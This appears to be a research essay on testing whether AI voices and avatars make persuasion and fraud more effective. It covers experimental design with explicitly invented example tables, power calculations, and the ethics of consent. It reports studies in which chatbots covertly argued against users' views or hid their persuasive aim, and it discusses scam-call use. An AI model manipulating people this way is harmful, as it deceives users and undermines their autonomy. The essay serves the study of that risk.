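OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. It assesses three risks under the Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Testers also looked for scams and manipulation, and OpenAI scored the safety of the models' replies on subjects such as emotional reliance. But the card reports no experiment on whether the voice changed listeners' beliefs or choices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with images, but these check whether the model responds safely to prohibited requests, not whether images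 help it persuade people.

Outside researchers have tested whether models will attempt harmful persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. A fraudster needs a model that will attempt persuasion, but these results don't show whether the attempts would succeed or whether a voice would help.

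### Thirteen versions of one message

To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers could start with the four face-voice pairings in the two-by-two design. Each face and voice would be one that people judge trustworthy (favourable) or untrustworthy (unfavourable) when they see or hear it alone.

Four more versions would pair each of those faces with a neutral voice and each of those voices with a neutral face. The remaining five would be a text, two audio recordings and two silent videos with subtitles. The table shows invented results for average belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100.

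| | Favourable voice | Neutral voice | Unfavourable voice | No voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable face | 61 | 54 | 45 | 51 |
| Neutral face | 55 | – | 45 | – |
| Unfavourable face | 47 | 46 | 43 | 45 |
| No face | 53 | – | 44 | 48 |

The two matched pairs average 52, the two mixed pairs 46, and the four versions with one neutral channel 50. These averages distinguish between the three hypotheses about agreement.

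| Comparison | Difference | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs minus mixed pairs | 6 | Whether agreement matters at all |
| Matched pairs minus half-neutral versions | 2 | Consistency preference |
| Half-neutral versions minus mixed pairs | 4 | Mismatch penalty |

If each cue simply added its own effect, all three differences would be zero. In this example, two-thirds of the effect of agreement comes from the penalty for mismatch.

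A test with only two conditions, the text and the most favourable video, would show a gain of 13 points, from 48 to 61. Of that gain, 2 points come from presenting the message as a video, 5 from the favourable voice, 4 from the favourable face and only 2 from the match between them.

The researchers should also look at the two matched pairs separately. If the effects of voice and face simply add up, the unfavourable pair should score 41, because the unfavourable voice lowers the average score of 50 by 5 points and the unfavourable face lowers it by 4. The pair's higher score of 43 supports a preference for consistency. If only the favourable pair scored higher than predicted, the likelier explanation would be that appealing cues strengthen each other, as Rezlescu's experiment with vowels suggested.

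This analysis assumes that the neutral face and voice fall halfway between the favourable and unfavourable ones, which the researchers can check in a pilot study. It also assumes that a neutral channel neither fits nor clashes with the other channel. If viewers find a neutral face slightly wrong for a warm voice, the test will overstate the consistency preference and understate the mismatch penalty.

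Words are also a channel, so a gloomy face and voice can agree with each other but not with a cheerful script. Researchers testing trustworthiness can avoid most of this problem by using a plainly worded script. To study emotion, they would also need a gloomy script, such as a warning to sell before the price collapses. If the words, voice and face can each be cheerful or gloomy, there are eight combinations, and all three channels agree in only two of them.

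Measuring discernment requires true and false messages that are otherwise alike. The researchers could collect facts about real companies and write a true and a false version of each, for example that revenue rose last year and that it fell. If claims of a rise and claims of a fall are true equally often, participants can't use optimistic wording to tell which messages are false.

### Keeping everything else equal

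Versions that use the same script contain the same number of claims but differ in duration, because most people read faster than a voice speaks. Researchers could match the durations by revealing the text at the speed of speech. Each word should stay on the screen, because readers might otherwise feel the same urge to act that Mariadassou's team found with disappearing text. A second text version that people read at their own pace would show how much the timed display itself changes the result.

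The researchers should generate each pairing of face and voice separately so that the lip-sync is equally good in all of them. If they dubbed a new voice onto a finished video, the mixed pairs would have worse lip-sync, and viewers might react to that instead of the mismatch in trustworthiness. All the faces and voices should also be equally realistic. Pilot participants can rate each face and voice alone, which would reveal whether the unfavourable voice sounds untrustworthy or merely artificial.

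A voice may also fit a face because of the speaker's perceived identity rather than trustworthiness. For example, if the favourable voice sounds older than the unfavourable one, it may fit an older face better. Matching age, sex and accent in every pairing removes this problem, but the results may then apply only to the kind of speaker tested.

One face and one voice of each kind would be too few, because the effect of agreement may vary between sets of speakers. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over four sets has a standard error of 0.2/√4 = 0.1 from this variation alone, however many people take part. With 40 sets, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

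The researchers also have to check that the mismatches are noticeable. A separate group that has not judged the message could rate how well each face and voice fit together. If even this group can't tell the matched pairs from the mixed ones, a null result would be weak evidence about the effect of noticeable mismatches.

Participants in the main experiment should report any suspicion of fakery only at the end, because asking earlier would put them on guard. The analysis shouldn't compare only people who were equally suspicious. A mismatch between text, voice and face may reduce belief by causing suspicion, and in that case the comparison would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

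### How many people the test needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. For a main effect, such as the difference between the two voices, the total number of participants is

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. For d = 0.2, this gives 4 × 7.84/0.04 = 784 people, half of whom hear each voice.

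The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of four averages, each based on only a quarter of the participants. Its variance is four times as large, and the formula becomes

N = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

| Effect | Size (standard deviations) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable versus unfavourable voice | 0.2 | 784 |
| Interaction of voice and face | 0.2 | 3,136 |
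| Interaction of voice and face | 0.1 | 12,544 |

The interaction is twice the difference between matched and mixed pairs, so an interaction of 0.2 means that matched pairs score 0.1 higher. Tyulina and colleagues found a difference of about 0.04, or an interaction of 0.08. Reliably detecting an interaction of that size with one rating per person would take about 19,600 people.

The second row requires 784 people for each of the four basic pairings. Testing all thirteen versions with 784 people each would take 10,192 people, close to the number in DeepMind's nine studies. Such an experiment could by itself detect a consistency preference or a mismatch penalty of about 0.09 standard deviations. A study that compares 421 chatbot users with 189 flashcard readers, as Google's safety report did, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more on a continuous scale.

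If half of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations equals 10 percentage points, and a fraudster could profit from a much smaller effect.

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure belief beforehand. If initial and final ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first rating reduces the number needed by about half. Showing each person several videos would also reduce the number, but it could change the result. In the avatar experiments by Navajas Fernández and colleagues, avatars lost much more trust when people also saw ordinary faces. Most targets of fraud see one caller and have no other version to compare, so showing each person one video is more realistic.

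The effect of agreement is an interaction, so testing whether it differs between true and false messages means comparing two interactions. If each person sees one message, detecting a gap of 0.2 between them would take 12,544 people, four times as many as detecting a single interaction of that size.

A non-significant result would not rule out an effect either. With 3,136 people, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction extends about 0.14 on each side of the estimate. Even if the estimate were zero, matched pairs could still score up to about 0.07 above mixed ones. The researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter.

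### Changing the avatar in a live conversation

*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes software that adds an avatar to an existing voice AI, for tests that use live conversation instead of recordings. The software uses the sound the AI plays to move the avatar's mouth, and doesn't change the AI's voice or how it generates replies. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one or one whose mouth moves with the speech.

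Such an experiment measures the avatar's total effect, because the format can change what both sides say, as in Albrecht and colleagues' comparison of text, voice and avatar. Hamada and Gu point out that measuring the body's direct effect would require giving everyone the same content, for example with recorded audio. Adjusting afterwards for how interesting the conversation was would not work, because the avatar may have influenced that too.

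The moving avatar adds movement as well as agreement between voice and face, so comparing it with the still avatar would not isolate the effect of agreement. A third avatar could move its mouth just as much but half a second behind the voice. Comparing the two moving avatars would then show the effect of timing, as the delayed soundtrack did in ten Brinke and Weisbuch's experiment.

The software can't yet reliably match the avatar's emotions to what the AI says, because it chooses expressions such as "happy" and "concerned" from the loudness and rhythm of the voice, not the meaning of the words. An avatar might look happy while the AI describes a loss. Researchers could hold the expression constant to study timing, but they would need a different method to study emotional agreement. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested the apparatus with participants.

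The software works with both ordinary voice services and models that researchers configure themselves. Testing an ordinary service would be more realistic, but its provider can change the voice or the model during the study. To test manipulation, researchers would also have to give the AI a persuasive goal, so they would probably need a model they control.

### Attitudes and actions

The outcome a study measures can change which version seems most dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 participants in the UK, in which AI models discussed real petitions with people in typed conversations lasting about seven minutes. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

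The models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second.

These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and the second is even less certain. The results for particular strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. An AI that could choose from all the strategies increased them the most, by 23.7 points.

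Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signatures increased mainly among those who had. An AI may therefore not need to change people's minds if it can get them to act on views they already hold.

A test of voices and faces should therefore measure both what people believe and what they do. Hearing a message instead of reading it might not strengthen the target's belief that a takeover is coming, but it might make it harder to put off buying the shares. In Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's experiment, the avatar's advantage over text was clear in people's choices but not in their attitudes.

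For the investment example, participants could rate how likely the takeover is, how trustworthy the adviser seems and how much they would like to own the shares. They could also decide how much of a real bonus to stake. Asking for this decision before the trust rating would keep the rating from influencing it. Signing a petition or staking a small bonus is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings, so even a large effect on either might not carry over to fraud.

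### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An experiment that pays people to watch a message measures how persuasive the message is once it has their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot as they chose. Their randomized experiment included 3,160 American voters who had already used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks.

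For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
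| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. Basic income came up in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it. But even among people who received the intended argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also shorter. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt group.

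The comparison somewhat favours the overt conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some people in the covert group had last discussed the subject weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of covert persuasion was 0.099, still less than a third of 0.36. The researchers caution against treating this estimate as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in this group.

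The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried to influence customers this way could lose some of them.

A scam call is more like the overt conversation, because a fraudster doesn't have to wait for investments to come up. But the target still has to answer the call and stay on the line. A convincing voice could matter at that stage even if it adds nothing to the arguments. In a field test, researchers should count everyone they tried to reach, including those who hang up. If a warm voice keeps more doubtful people on the line, comparing only people who finish the call could make that voice look less persuasive than it is.

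Velez and colleagues' platform included spoken conversation, but they did not compare voice with text. They studied one political issue and used a deliberately restrained chatbot, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive information. A pushier chatbot could have had more effect, but with a greater risk of detection.

### Consent and debriefing

People can't consent to a test of manipulation in the usual way, because a full description would reveal what to watch for. In one of the two political studies, Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, without naming the subject. In the other, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent, had the AI conceal its persuasive purpose and debriefed people afterwards.

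A general warning about persuasion would probably make all participants more suspicious, so the experiment might underestimate how many people believe the message in ordinary life. The warning could also reduce the differences between versions if wary viewers look harder for mismatches. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a more detailed warning.

Akbulut and colleagues limited the possible harm by inventing the funds, the food supplements and the non-profits that asked for donations. An ethics committee chaired by academics from outside Google DeepMind supervised the work. Participants thought they were risking a bonus, but no investment took place. Hackenburg's participants, by contrast, could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. That made the behaviour more realistic, but it also meant that signing had consequences outside the experiment.

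An actor who agrees to be recorded for a study may not want strangers to see a realistic video of them promoting worthless shares. Researchers could use invented faces and voices instead, and store the videos securely to prevent reuse. Cloning the voice of a participant's relative would make the test more like some real frauds, but would also use the relative's identity in a deception and could cause lasting distress.

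After the experiment, the researchers have to correct any false beliefs they created. DeepMind's debriefing included a video, written instructions and a compulsory comprehension quiz. A quiz shows that people understood the correction, but the false claim may still influence them, as it did in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments. Researchers should therefore ask about the claim again after the debriefing. They could also compare these answers across the thirteen versions to learn whether a well-matched face and voice make a false belief harder to correct.

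Debriefing makes it difficult to measure lasting effects. If researchers correct a false claim immediately, a survey a month later will measure the combined effect of the message and the correction. If they wait until after the survey, they leave people misinformed for a month. Researchers could correct false messages at once and study persistence only with true ones. They could also delay correcting trivial false claims, with an ethics committee's approval, but those results might not apply to more important claims.

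Persuasion can last for weeks. In an earlier part of Velez and colleagues' study, a chatbot that presented social media positively changed attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The team planned to survey people four weeks after the main experiment but cancelled because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the overt conversation's much larger effect would have lasted.

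A follow-up also needs more people at the start. If only half return, as in the avatar study, a test that needs 3,136 people at the end has to begin with 6,272. The researchers would have to check whether more people dropped out of some versions than others.

### Simulated participants

Using AI models in place of people would avoid most of these ethical problems and cost far less. Google already does this for part of its testing. One chatbot plays a user who has to make a decision, another tries to influence that decision, and researchers count how often the second one uses manipulative tactics. This doesn't measure whether those tactics would work on a person.

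Even counts of manipulative tactics can be misleading when the users are simulated. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the AI used these tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the simulated users behaved differently.

Simulated users are even less suited to testing the effects of voice and face. A model that receives only a transcript has no voice or face to combine with the words. Even a model that can process sound and video may not respond to them as people do.

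Researchers could still use simulations to find scripts that lead the AI to make extra claims, estimate how long conversations will last and remove instructions that make the AI say something dangerous before a study begins. Models could also sort through thousands of possible face and voice pairings, but researchers should have people rate the ones they plan to use.
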